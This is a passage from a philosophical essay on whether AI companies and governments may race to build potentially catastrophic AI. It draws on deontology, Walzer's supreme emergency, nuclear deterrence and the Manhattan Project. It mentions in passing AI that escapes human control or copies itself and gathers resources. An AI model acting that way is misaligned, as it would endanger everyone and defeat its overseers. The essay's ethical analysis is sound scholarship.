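Glover discussed a similar idea, which he named after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person takes no part in lies. Lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live like this but thought that others often suffer because they keep their hands clean. He recalled the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who is in a lake of fire after a wicked life. Her one good deed was to give a beggar an onion, and an angel tries to pull her out with it. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that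 the onion is hers, and it breaks.

The story fits somebody who refuses to shoot in order to feel virtuous, but most deontologists object to killing for a different reason. They say the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient because that patient has a claim against being killed. Judith Jarvis Thomson's case of the repentant poisoner supports this view. If he cared only about his own moral record, he would kill a sixth person to save the five he had poisoned, yet Thomson says he may not.

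This raises the standard puzzle about constraints, often called the paradox of deontology. If killings of this kind are so terrible, why is the surgeon not allowed to commit one to prevent five? All six patients have the same right. By refusing, the surgeon respects one person's right but leaves five others to suffer the wrong that the constraint forbids.

One reply is that rights are claims on particular people. The healthy patient can tell the surgeon that preventing the five other killings, however dreadful they are, is not the patient's responsibility. Another reply, close to Johnson's point about inviolability, is that people have a lower standing if others may kill them whenever doing so would prevent two killings. If the surgeon were permitted to kill one patient to prevent five killings, all six patients would have that lower standing, including the five who survived.

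Neither reply is fully satisfying. The first explains why the healthy patient has a complaint against the surgeon, but not why that complaint should outweigh the deaths of five people who have also done nothing wrong. In response to the second, the five might say they would gladly give up some standing to stay alive.

A threshold helps with this puzzle only when the numbers are large. If an agent who kills must save more than 100 times as many people, the surgeon may kill one patient to prevent 101 killings. This avoids the absolutist's worst result, in which a million people die because nobody would kill one. But the surgeon still may not kill one patient to prevent five killings, which is as puzzling as it was without the threshold.

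The risk the careful developer imposes and the risk it averts both fall on the world's eight billion people, so the size of the population doesn't change the ratio between them. In the invented race, the developer averts 1.6 times as much risk as it imposes, which is a worse ratio than the surgeon's five to one. A proportional threshold high enough to rule out the surgeon's act therefore wouldn't justify the developer's. Only a fixed threshold, with all its problems, would let the developer appeal to the size of the world's population.

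The developer's act is easier to defend than that of a surgeon who kills one person to prevent five killings, because the people the developer endangers also face less danger from the rival. But if the surgeon is wrong to kill, the developer can't justify its act merely by showing that it does slightly more good than harm.

### Whether the rival can still change its mind

The substitution claim is a prediction about what someone else will do. The people running a rival company are also deciding what to do, partly based on what they expect the developer to do. If the danger came from an asteroid instead, the developer could only estimate the odds and act on them.

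In the version of Jim's story with a hundred captives, 18 die if Jim refuses and 15 die if he joins in, assuming nothing will change Pedro's mind. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Jim's refusal would shame Pedro into sparing everybody. Refusing would then lead to 14.4 deaths on average, fewer than joining in. Even a utilitarian would therefore refuse, so Jim no longer needs a constraint to justify refusing.

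A smaller chance of persuading the rival also matters. Suppose a credible offer to stop from the careful developer would lower the rival's chance of building its system from 90% to 80%. Racing would then avert 6 percentage points of risk instead of 8, and the ratio of averted to imposed risk would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. The developer should use the lower ratio even if it never makes the offer, because it can't justify endangering people by citing a danger it could have removed by talking.

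If a rival has already trained a deadly system and will release it tomorrow, the developer may have no way left to influence its choice. But people are too quick to assume that a rival won't change course at earlier stages. Irving avoids this mistake by proposing a pause that ends only if nobody joins. Scott Alexander also wants the companies to bargain first, and would race only if that failed. But AI companies train new models every few months, so they can bargain again each time, and a developer can't infer from one refusal what its rival will say next year.

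A company should be even slower to treat its own conduct as fixed. An employee may reasonably predict that the company will train its next model whatever she does, but the chief executive can't, because the chief executive decides whether to train it.

### When every competitor makes the same claim

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, criticise the race argument in a different setting. They are concerned with the harm that people might do to conscious AI systems, particularly digital copies of human brains. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind creates such a mind, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the company repeatedly erases her memory, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and deletes copies of her.

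OpenMind might argue that if it paused to treat Emma properly, less ethical companies would capture the market and digital minds would be worse off. Bradley and Saad answer that this reasoning has a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acted on it, they would create the competition each feared, much of which would disappear if they all ignored it. Bradley and Saad grant that this objection may not be decisive, since the ethics of technological races is "admittedly vexed". They also think the leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race.

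Their objection also applies to dangerous AI. Suppose that two companies both follow the rule "build the system only if the other company will". If each expects the other to build, both will build, and if each expects the other to hold back, neither will. The companies follow the same rule and predict correctly in both cases, but they put everyone in danger only in the first. Their beliefs about each other decide the outcome, so an executive who says publicly that a race is inevitable helps to cause one.

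This explains the problem better than asking, "What if everyone did that?" As Glover notes, the philosopher David Lyons argued that the question adds nothing once we describe the act fully. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but if every biologist took a weapons job that an equally able person would otherwise take, the outcome would be no worse than it already was. Glover also warned that acting as if everyone else would do the right thing can be disastrous when they don't. A country that disarmed on that assumption might be the only one to do so, and its enemies might destroy it.

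A self-fulfilling belief can be true. During a run on a currency, people sell because others are selling, and someone who refuses on principle will lose a lot of money without stopping the run. Glover called such processes spirals. He thought that anyone who cares about consequences has to count an act's contribution to a spiral, although people often can't know when one is starting or how fast it will grow. A small AI company that joins late can fairly say that it didn't start the spiral of AI development and can't end it. That defense is harder for the leading companies to make, because the others watch what they do.

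Glover also asked whether it would be dangerous for such reasoning to become popular. He thought a consequentialist could consistently act on it in a few cases and keep quiet about it. AI companies have instead made the argument openly. Anthropic sets out its version of the race argument in a public safety policy, where every competitor can read and adopt it. This openness is admirable and lets outsiders object, but rivals can also infer from it that Anthropic will probably not stop before they do.

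The competitors' positions aren't fully symmetrical, because they can't all be the most careful. If four companies each believe that they are the safest, at least three are wrong. Williams argued that an act that is right in its circumstances can set a bad precedent only through some confusion, since anyone who copied it in the same circumstances would also be acting rightly. He added that such confusions have real effects. In an AI race, the confusion arises when a careless company copies a careful one because it believes that it is the careful one.

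A company should be wary of its own judgement that it is safer than its rivals. Its staff chose to work there and see its precautions up close, but they know their competitors mostly through rumours and published failures. The same is true at every other company. An honest developer might still conclude that it is safer, but it should want that judgement to come from someone who works for neither it nor its rivals.

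Vitalik Buterin made a moral version of this objection in November 2026, though he said he had only "medium confidence" in all of it. He judged Alexander by Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is a symmetric weapon, since "the bad guys' punches hit just as hard". Buterin thinks Alexander's plan for the careful companies to race ahead is the exact opposite of those ideals. More computing power is symmetric in this sense, because it helps a careless developer as much as a careful one.

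Buterin's test is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. He thinks people who feel they must win because they are right are often attacking somebody with equally good grounds for feeling the same. His example is a bitter dispute among Bitcoin's developers and users, and he quotes a Chinese podcast about it that describes tragedy as a collision between two things that are both right. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also expects the plan to cause mistrust among the safety-focused companies, which would have to trust one another to pause together.

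His argument works well against a developer that relies only on its good intentions, since its rivals may have good intentions too. It works less well against a developer with evidence that it is more careful, because two equally sincere companies can differ in how well they secure their models.

### Elections, armies and doomsday devices

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the burden of proof is on the people who keep building. If you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, he writes, the obvious thing to do is stop and, ideally, tell everybody else to stop too. Anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason". This is close to the threshold deontologist's view, because he treats the act as wrong on its face but allows that a strong enough reason could justify it. He also accepts that the world as a whole should work for a global pause while preparing for its failure. But he doubts that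 every individual has to do both, which leaves room for some people to refuse to build even if others should keep building.

In a reply that Pace quotes at length, Alexander tells Buterin that he has always favoured a fair bargain. He rejects the idea that when bargaining fails, people should pressure the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He compares this to several demands that most of his readers would refuse. He thinks both American parties are full of dishonest people, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a campaign. He hates war but wouldn't ask good people to desert Ukraine's army. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it so as not to leave it to bad people.

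Ben Pace replied on 3 December with his own analogies. In the first, Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are raising a force to overthrow it. A group of citizens raises a second militia, which plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to blackmail the leading power, and Thirdistan is racing to do so first. In a third, people are building an addictive social network that kills its users, to beat a rival network that does the same. Finally, Pace imagines working for an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because its competitor is building one and the company believes its own people are more upstanding and "slightly smarter about safety".

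| Alexander's analogy | Pace's analogy | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the better of two bad parties | Backing a second militia against the cartels | One party has to win an election, but neither militia has to win, and a government could arrest both |
| Serving in Ukraine's army | Working for the slightly safer builder of a doomsday device | The army fights an invader, while the device endangers everyone |
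| Keeping nuclear weapons while enemies have them | Racing to build a new arsenal before Badistan does | One country keeps a danger that already exists, while the other creates a new one to gain power |
| Staying on Twitter | Joining the less bad of two deadly networks | One more Twitter user does little harm, but the network kills people whoever runs it |

Choosing the best builder is a little like voting if superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, because somebody has to win. It is more like choosing a militia if a government could stop all the builders. The American government could stop the companies within its borders, but no government could stop builders everywhere.

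AI is much closer to Pace's analogy on the second pair. A Ukrainian soldier fires at invaders of his country, whereas an AI developer with a 10% chance of killing everyone endangers its customers, its competitors and many people who have never heard of it. Alexander doesn't claim his analogies are perfect, but they all leave out the most troubling feature of the AI case, which is that the lesser evil might itself kill everyone.

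Pace's third pair also fits AI better, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and the companies are trying to create a new danger. But Alexander could fairly reply that a country with a nuclear-armed enemy has much the same reason to acquire weapons as to keep them.

Two of Pace's stories are also too easy because the greater evil is already gone, leaving nothing for the lesser one to prevent. He supposes that the government has already defeated the cartels, or that the leading power has already foiled Badistan, and asks whether it should reward or punish the group that was racing to get there first. Alexander is worried about what to do while the cartels are still winning and nobody can stop them. In that situation, many Mexicans might reluctantly support the second militia.

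The doomsday company example avoids this problem because the competitor is still building its own device. Pace asks whether he should stay or quit, and it is easy to tell him to quit because his company's device is only "slightly" less likely to go off than the competitor's. The choice would be much harder if it were a hundred times less likely to go off and the competitor were certain to finish unless his company finished first.

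## When the rival is a state: emergency, deterrence and conflicting rights

A government that stays out of the AI race might break a promise to defend its citizens, while a company that stays out breaks no such promise. Citizens have a right not to be attacked or live under foreign domination, and their government has a duty to secure that right. If a hostile state is about to build AI that could overpower the country, the government may be able to do its duty only by building such AI first, or by letting its companies do so. But such AI might kill everyone, and people also have a right not to face that danger. The government therefore seems to act against somebody's rights whatever it does.

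This argument is harder to answer than a company's version. A critic can tell a company that rights limit what it may do to get the good results it hopes for. Here both sides appeal to rights, so someone who takes rights seriously can't dismiss either claim.

Philosophers understand such clashes in two ways. Suppose a rescuer takes a stranger's boat to reach a drowning swimmer. On the more familiar view, the rescuer overrides the owner's right, but the owner still has it. Specificationists think the owner only ever had a right that nobody take the boat without a good enough reason, so the rescuer overrides no right. On their view, the two rights don't conflict once all their exceptions are spelled out.

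Specificationism is tidy, but it requires us to know who should win before we can say what anyone's rights are. It also has trouble explaining why the rescuer should pay for any damage to the boat. And it doesn't clearly favour the government. The right not to be endangered may lapse when a country is in peril, but the citizens' right to protection may never have included protection by such dangerous means. A crime victim's right to police protection, for example, doesn't include a right to have the police torture a suspect's daughter to provide it.

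The second suggestion is closer to how duties of protection normally work. A bodyguard has to take risks for a client but may not drag a passer-by into the path of a bullet. Most deontologists think the passer-by's claim to be left alone is stricter than the client's claim to be helped. A duty to protect some people therefore doesn't by itself permit a government to endanger others. The government needs a further justification, and governments usually appeal to an emergency.

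### Norway's neutrality

The bystanders to the AI race include everyone in countries that aren't taking part. The American or Chinese government owes its own citizens protection, but it has no such arrangement with people in Kenya or Peru. Its citizens can't give it a power over foreigners that they don't have themselves.

Britain faced a similar problem in the first winter of the Second World War. Germany depended on Swedish iron ore. When the Baltic froze, the ore went by rail to the Norwegian port of Narvik, and German ships carried it south inside Norway's waters to avoid the British navy. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, wanted to mine those waters. He expected Germany to fight for its ore, which would bring the war to a neutral country. He told the Cabinet that a German victory would be fatal to every small country in Europe, and that "small nations must not tie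 our hands".

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) shares Churchill's view of the Nazis but rejects his case for mining Norwegian waters. The main purpose of the laws of neutrality was to keep Norwegians alive, though Churchill wrote as if they mainly sheltered Germany. Perhaps the Norwegians ought to have joined the fight, but that was for them to decide, not Britain. Neutrals may be blind or selfish, Walzer writes, but "these faults do not turn them into the resources of the righteous".

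Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Germany was responding less to the mines than to months of British planning, which its agents had followed. It occupied Norway for the rest of the war and kept its supply of ore.

Britain's plan exposed Norwegians to danger for a cause that would also benefit them, without any intention of killing them. A state does the same to neutral countries when it races to build dangerous AI. Walzer still thought Britain needed a very strong justification. He believed such a justification was possible, but that Britain did not have one in April 1940.

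### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer took the name of that justification, *supreme emergency*, from Churchill's memorandum. The danger must be both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind". The enslavement or massacre of a people qualifies, but ordinary defeat doesn't, since countries survive lost territory, heavy reparations and humiliated leaders. Even in a supreme emergency, a government may attack the innocent only if it has no other way to win.

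Walzer's main example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. France had fallen, and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could attack Germany. A 1941 study found that of the planes that managed to attack their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so they could hit a city but not a factory. Walzer thinks Britain's leaders could justifiably bomb German cities in those two years, because the alternative seemed to be a Nazi victory. He describes this as wagering a definite crime against an immeasurable evil.

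Walzer sets strict limits on the emergency exemption. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were both in the war, and Churchill acknowledged that there were other ways to win. Britain kept bombing cities for almost three more years. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans in all, most of them civilians, and most of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. Walzer also insists that the victims still had their rights when Britain overrode them, which in that respect makes him a threshold deontologist rather than a specificationist.

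Walzer is least sure about a danger that threatens only one country. An individual may not kill innocent people to save herself, yet he is inclined to let a community kill them to save itself. He admits that he can't fully explain the difference.

Daniel Statman centred his 2006 criticism on this. Benbaji sets it out with an imaginary small, decent country that a large, evil one is about to exterminate. The small country can save itself only with weapons that will kill more innocent people than it has citizens. Many people would let it use them. But this does not seem justifiable as the lesser evil, because the weapons would kill more innocent people than they would save.

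Statman thinks self-defence explains the permission better, if anything can. Someone under attack may kill ten guilty attackers to save one life, so numbers matter much less. The International Court of Justice used similar language in 1996, when it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence if its survival were at stake. But self-defence justifies harming people who are responsible for the threat, and a German child in 1941 was not. Statman therefore concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

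Benbaji tries to save the exemption by arguing that murder is worse than ordinary murder when the killers act on the belief that their victims have no moral worth, so preventing a genocide of that kind might justify causing even more deaths. This reasonably explains why Nazism seems exceptional, but it narrows the exemption, because a state that wanted to dominate its rivals without denying their humanity would not qualify.

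The self-defence reading does not justify a state in endangering neutral countries. Benbaji gives the example that the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of lives. The reading also does not easily cover a rival that builds uncontrollable AI through carelessness, since the rival isn't attacking anyone. Walzer's reading fits that case better, because an accident can destroy a community as thoroughly as an invasion can.

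Other critics want to tighten the exemption. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz (2011) finds Walzer's version too vague and proposes one on which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. According to *The supreme emergency of war* (2014), if such emergencies exist, only they can justify going to war. The just war theorist Brian Orend thinks that a country in a supreme emergency does wrong whatever it does. He advises it to exhaust other measures, announce its intentions, appeal for international help, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success. A government that followed his advice in the AI race would have to tell other countries how much danger its AI posed to them and ask for their help before going ahead.

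### Whether a Chinese lead would qualify

Dario Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world describes something that might become a supreme emergency. It doesn't yet meet the condition of imminence, since Chinese developers are behind. Even if they took the lead, several more things would have to happen before anyone lost their freedom. China's advantage would have to be big enough to defeat other countries' defences, including their nuclear weapons. It would have to outlast the next American model. The AI would have to obey the Chinese government, and the government would have to decide to use it for conquest. If overtaking America and each of these four further steps had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. (The real odds are unknown, and the steps are not independent.)

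A defender of racing can reply that a country that waited to respond to the threat of domination until its rival had superintelligence might have no time left. On this view, a danger counts as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm is years away. That is a sensible amendment, but the government then needs evidence that the last chance is about to pass. Churchill was already calling the situation a supreme emergency before the fighting in the west had begun.

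Walzer himself resists going to war over what a regime might do. "We don't want to fight until we are threatened," he writes of preventive war, "because only then can we rightly fight." In a later preface he argues that the 2003 American invasion of Iraq had no just cause, because governments should go to war over the evil a regime is doing rather than the evil it is capable of. He did support containing Iraq through an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones. Restricting sales of advanced chips to China is a much milder form of containment, and it endangers nobody in Kenya.

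The two dangers that people use to justify racing are also in tension. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet assumes it would remain under the Chinese state's control. If advanced AI is easy to control, China could use it for conquest, but building it first would carry little risk of extinction. If it is hard to control, racing is very dangerous, but China could not rely on it for conquest. A government that isn't sure which is true has to take both possibilities seriously, but it shouldn't mix the consequences of one with those of the other.

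China's leaders could use the same argument. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could claim the exemption too, and it is hard to see why they couldn't. If falling behind in AI would be an emergency for America, it would be one for China too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought that American companies were close to human-level AI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". America could therefore cause another emergency by racing to prevent a Chinese lead.

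### Comparing domination with extinction

Even if the danger of domination is real and close, a government still has to decide how much risk of extinction it may impose to avert that danger. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that people's views on nuclear weapons tended to depend on whether they feared nuclear war or the Soviets more. The same is probably true of AI and China, but it would be better to base those views on reasons than on fear.

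Suppose, as an invented example, that racing cuts a country's chance of foreign domination from 20% to 5% but adds 5 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. Racing averts three times as much risk as it imposes, but the harms are different. If domination is less than a third as bad as extinction, racing does more harm than good. Under a proportional threshold of 2, domination must be more than two-thirds as bad as extinction for racing to be permissible. Under a threshold of 3 it must be worse than extinction, and under a threshold of 10 it must be more than three times as bad.

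Few people think that living under a foreign dictatorship is worse than everyone dying. Walzer says that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" was never really believable, and that deterrence was attractive because it seemed to avoid both. Conquered peoples have often regained their freedom, as the countries of Eastern Europe did after four decades, but nobody recovers from extinction. The strongest reply is that a dictatorship could make itself permanent by using AI to watch everyone and to replace the soldiers who might otherwise change sides. A permanent tyranny would be much closer to being as bad as extinction, especially if it were as cruel as Nazi rule.

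A lesser-evil justification requires the averted harm to be much greater than the imposed one. Some philosophers deny that lives and liberty share a common scale. They may be right, but if nobody can compare the two, a government that wants to race can't show that it meets this requirement. We can still make rough comparisons in extreme cases. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth accepting to avoid certain enslavement, but a 50% chance would not be worth accepting to avoid a small loss of influence.

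The two harms also fall on different people. When a careful company races a careless one, everyone it endangers might also be saved from the same death. But the 1.4 billion people in China already live under the government whose domination America wants to prevent. If America races only to avoid Chinese domination, a shopkeeper in Chengdu faces an added risk of death and gets little or nothing in return. She is much like the healthy patient whose organs would save five strangers.

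### Nuclear deterrence

The great powers have already spent decades endangering innocent people to protect their own citizens. Under nuclear deterrence, a country prevents an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people in the attacking country and elsewhere, and the fallout might destroy the human race. Kavka thought it could be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

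John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez made the fullest absolutist case against deterrence in a 1987 book. They argued that the West's deterrent depended on a threat to destroy Soviet cities, and therefore on an intention to kill innocent people if the threat failed. They held that it is always wrong to intend to kill the innocent, even on a condition everyone hopes will never arise. In their view, a president's secret bluff would not make the policy acceptable, because the officers and citizens who upheld it would still intend the killing. They concluded that the West had to give up its deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own, and accepted that this might well lead to Soviet domination. They also rejected attempts to settle the matter by comparing outcomes, because they thought nobody could measure lost liberty against the deaths in a nuclear war.

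McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, had already attacked an earlier version of the argument from intentions, although he too opposed deterrence. He starts with a dilemma. If the ban on such intentions isn't absolute, peace and freedom might outweigh it. If it is absolute, keeping a deterrent that is never fired is as wrong as destroying cities.

Even people who used the argument did not seem to believe its absolute version. The American Catholic bishops condemned any intention to kill the innocent but gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The philosopher Barrie Paskins called for deep cuts rather than immediate abolition, comparing the West to a man having an affair with a woman who might kill herself if he suddenly left her. McMahan remarks that neither the bishops nor Paskins would have allowed anyone who was burning cities to stop only gradually.

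McMahan then imagines two countries that both face a hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if it attacks. Incertia's leaders have scruples and deliberately leave the question open. The hostile power senses this and is more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10% chance of being attacked and an even chance of retaliating. Incertia is then five times as likely to use its weapons. If we judged the countries only by their leaders' intentions, we would condemn Sinceria and excuse Incertia, which McMahan finds absurd.

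In his other example, only the head of state can release the nuclear weapons, and would never do so. Keeping the weapons protects millions of people and carries no risk that anyone will fire them. Under the argument, the policy is still wrong because the officers don't know the leader is bluffing and sincerely intend to obey an order to launch.

McMahan proposes looking at the risk of wrongdoing instead. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that risks such wrongdoing in one's name. This rule can give way if abandoning deterrence would have much worse consequences, so the size of the risk matters a great deal.

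This argument is more useful for judging AI, because the absolutist one barely applies to AI developers, who don't intend to kill anyone under any conditions. McMahan mainly worried that a government might use its weapons deliberately, whereas a government that races to build AI risks killing people by accident. That is less wicked than killing them deliberately, but citizens who support the race still have reason to ask what might happen to other people in their name.

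Nuclear deterrence shows that a state can endanger the whole world for decades while most people live normally and hardly think about the danger. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to making drivers careful by tying babies to their bumpers. Walzer replied that the babies would suffer, while the hostages of deterrence "lead normal lives". Deterrence is therefore less cruel than Ramsey's comparison suggests, but also much easier to tolerate. People can also live normally under the risk from AI, which makes imposing it less cruel and easier to tolerate in the same way.

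In other respects the precedent gives racing less support than it seems to. A deterrent protects a country without being used. AI protects a country against a rival's AI only if the country builds it and relies on it, which is also what makes it dangerous. Deterrence also doesn't require a lead, since a country that can survive an attack and strike back can deter an enemy with more missiles. Proponents of racing argue that America must stay ahead, which gives China a reason to try to catch up. And barring accidents, somebody has to launch a missile, while the worst fear about AI is that it would act without anyone's order.

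The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not prove that deterrence was a good gamble. We would have seen the same peace whether the risk was small or it was large and we were lucky.

Walzer calls the threats behind nuclear deterrence immoral but thinks they may be necessary for now, because a country without them would be at the mercy of a nuclear enemy. He describes the result as a supreme emergency that has become permanent, and concludes that governments have a duty to look for a way out and "even to take risks" to find one. Someone who defends the AI race on the same grounds should accept the same duty, which would mean risking part of a lead to test whether China would agree to slow down.

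### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build the atomic bomb is an even closer precedent, because its scientists considered a danger to the entire world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. The competing danger was that Hitler would get the bomb first.

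In a report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. At extreme temperatures, the losses fell to about 1.6 times the gains. But reaching those temperatures would take bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration", according to the report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, another physical effect would carry energy away and prevent a chain reaction.

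Häggström points out that the report's last sentence calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He finds it troubling that the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead in July 1945 anyway, but the report dates from 1946, so the people who approved the test relied on earlier calculations. Häggström sees a similar statement in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released the model.

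In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote that Arthur Compton, who directed part of the bomb project, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Compton reportedly also said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity. The three-in-a-million figure was published second-hand, fourteen years after the test, and the physicists calculated energies rather than odds in their report. The figure is therefore better read as a sign of how Compton thought about the problem than as a measurement.

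Even so, a developer that puts the chance that its own system will kill everyone at 10% exceeds Compton's limit by a factor of more than 30,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, his limit would have allowed some 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also seems to have considered extinction far worse than conquest by the worst regime of the century. A government that would accept a 10% risk of extinction to avoid a smaller risk of domination must believe that domination is worse.

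The precedent is weaker as a guide to measuring AI risk. Whether the air would burn was a single question about known physical processes, which three physicists could answer on paper. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI system whose behaviour its developers don't fully understand. After the first test left the atmosphere intact, there was also much less reason to worry about similar bombs, whereas each new AI model is more capable than the last. These differences give AI developers reason to be more cautious than Compton.

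The Manhattan Project is most useful as an example of a race that continued after the reason for it had disappeared. Many of the scientists were refugees from Europe who had urged the American government to build the bomb because they feared a German one. Walzer writes that their emergency ended in November 1944, when they learned that German scientists had made little progress. By then the scientists had no power to stop the project. Albert Einstein, who had helped to persuade President Roosevelt, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger." Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and the United States dropped the bomb on Japan, which had never posed the danger that prompted the project.

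Defenders of the atomic bombing of Japan argued that it prevented an even bloodier invasion. Walzer answers that the invasion was also an American plan, and seemed necessary only because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender. Truman's government was averting a slaughter that it was threatening to carry out. Walzer thinks it owed the Japanese people "an experiment in negotiation" before using the bomb.

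Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on its bomb. He is the only scientist known to have resigned from the project for that reason. He later recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

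AI companies have all of these motives, and a great deal of money as well. Anthropic has at least promised in writing to delay development under some conditions if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, which is similar to Rotblat's rule, applied to a company. A government that says it is racing only because of China could make a similar promise, and say now what it would have to learn about China's AI programme to stop.

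## Consent, and who may decide for those at risk

A company that promises to stop once its rivals fall behind still decides for itself when that has happened, and it has not asked the people it endangers in the meantime whether they accept the danger. Defenders of racing have a good answer to the objection about consent. In the hypothetical race between a careful developer and its rival, everyone's chance of dying is 18% if the careful developer abstains and 15% if it races, so anyone who cares only about surviving would prefer that it race. If everyone has reason to accept the gamble, it is hard to see whose rights it would violate.

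Philosophers call this an *ex ante* argument because it rests on each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. It would not help the surgeon in Transplant, whose healthy patient has nothing to gain from the operation.

### Three people in suitcases

Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2023) describes a case in which breaking a constraint improves everyone's odds. A runaway trolley is about to hit two suitcases, and a third is on a footbridge above the track. Each suitcase has a person inside. Pushing the third one off the footbridge would stop the trolley but kill the person inside. You know that the three people are A, B and C, but not which suitcase each is in.

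*The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* describes a case in which three people each have a two-in-three chance of dying if you do nothing, and a one-in-three chance if you push one of them in front of a trolley. According to the paper, all three would rationally vote for you to push, and their families would want it too. Yet pushing someone in front of a trolley to save others is a standard example of what deontological constraints forbid.

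Ex-ante deontology is Kowalczyk's name for the view that the constraints still apply but people should act in everyone's interest when they can. On this view, you may push the suitcase, and a developer may race whenever racing lowers everyone's risk, even slightly. Premise 4 would then no longer have to require that the averted risk be *much* greater than the imposed one.

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues for a similar conclusion, starting from single individuals. It is fine to do what gives one person the best prospects, and dealing with a group may amount to dealing with many individuals. If racing improves the prospects of a nurse in Lima, a farmer in Kenya and everyone else, it seems fine to race. The first step is the weak point, because acting on one person's best prospects is fine if she agrees or if nobody can ask her, but much less clearly fine if she objects.

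Kowalczyk thinks ex-ante deontology has serious problems when people make several decisions over time. Suppose you open the suitcase on the footbridge before pushing it and find B inside. Pushing it can now only harm B, so you may no longer push. Whether you may save the other two people then depends on whether you looked inside, even though all three would have begged you not to look.

This problem doesn't arise with extinction, because everyone lives or dies together and no discovery could show that B alone will die. But the order of events still matters. People who would agree to let a developer enter a race because its rival is very likely to succeed have not agreed to let it switch on its system after the rival has gone bankrupt. The developer would need to check at each stage that the gamble is still in everyone's interest.

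Timing is also central to *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (Johnson, 2019), which asks whether someone may kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. The idea that a constraint governs each person's own actions explains why a surgeon may not kill to stop five other surgeons from killing, but it doesn't settle the case where all six killings would be her own. Johnson denies that she may kill once to keep her own total low, and makes constraints relative to the time as well as the agent, so that they govern what she does now.

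An AI company facing a version of this choice might say that releasing a risky model today will fund the research that makes its later, more powerful models safe. On Johnson's view, the company can't excuse today's wrong by pointing to worse wrongs it would otherwise commit itself, because it could choose not to build the later models.

Johnson's one victim and five victims are different people, whereas an AI developer endangers and protects the same people. But if the purpose of a constraint isn't to keep a total down, a developer doesn't satisfy it just by lowering everybody's risk. The people endangered could release the developer from the constraint by agreeing to the risk, but the ex ante argument shows only that they would have a reason to agree.

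### The patient who says no

Nick Bostrom wrote some of the founding work on the danger of extinction from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) nevertheless argues that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

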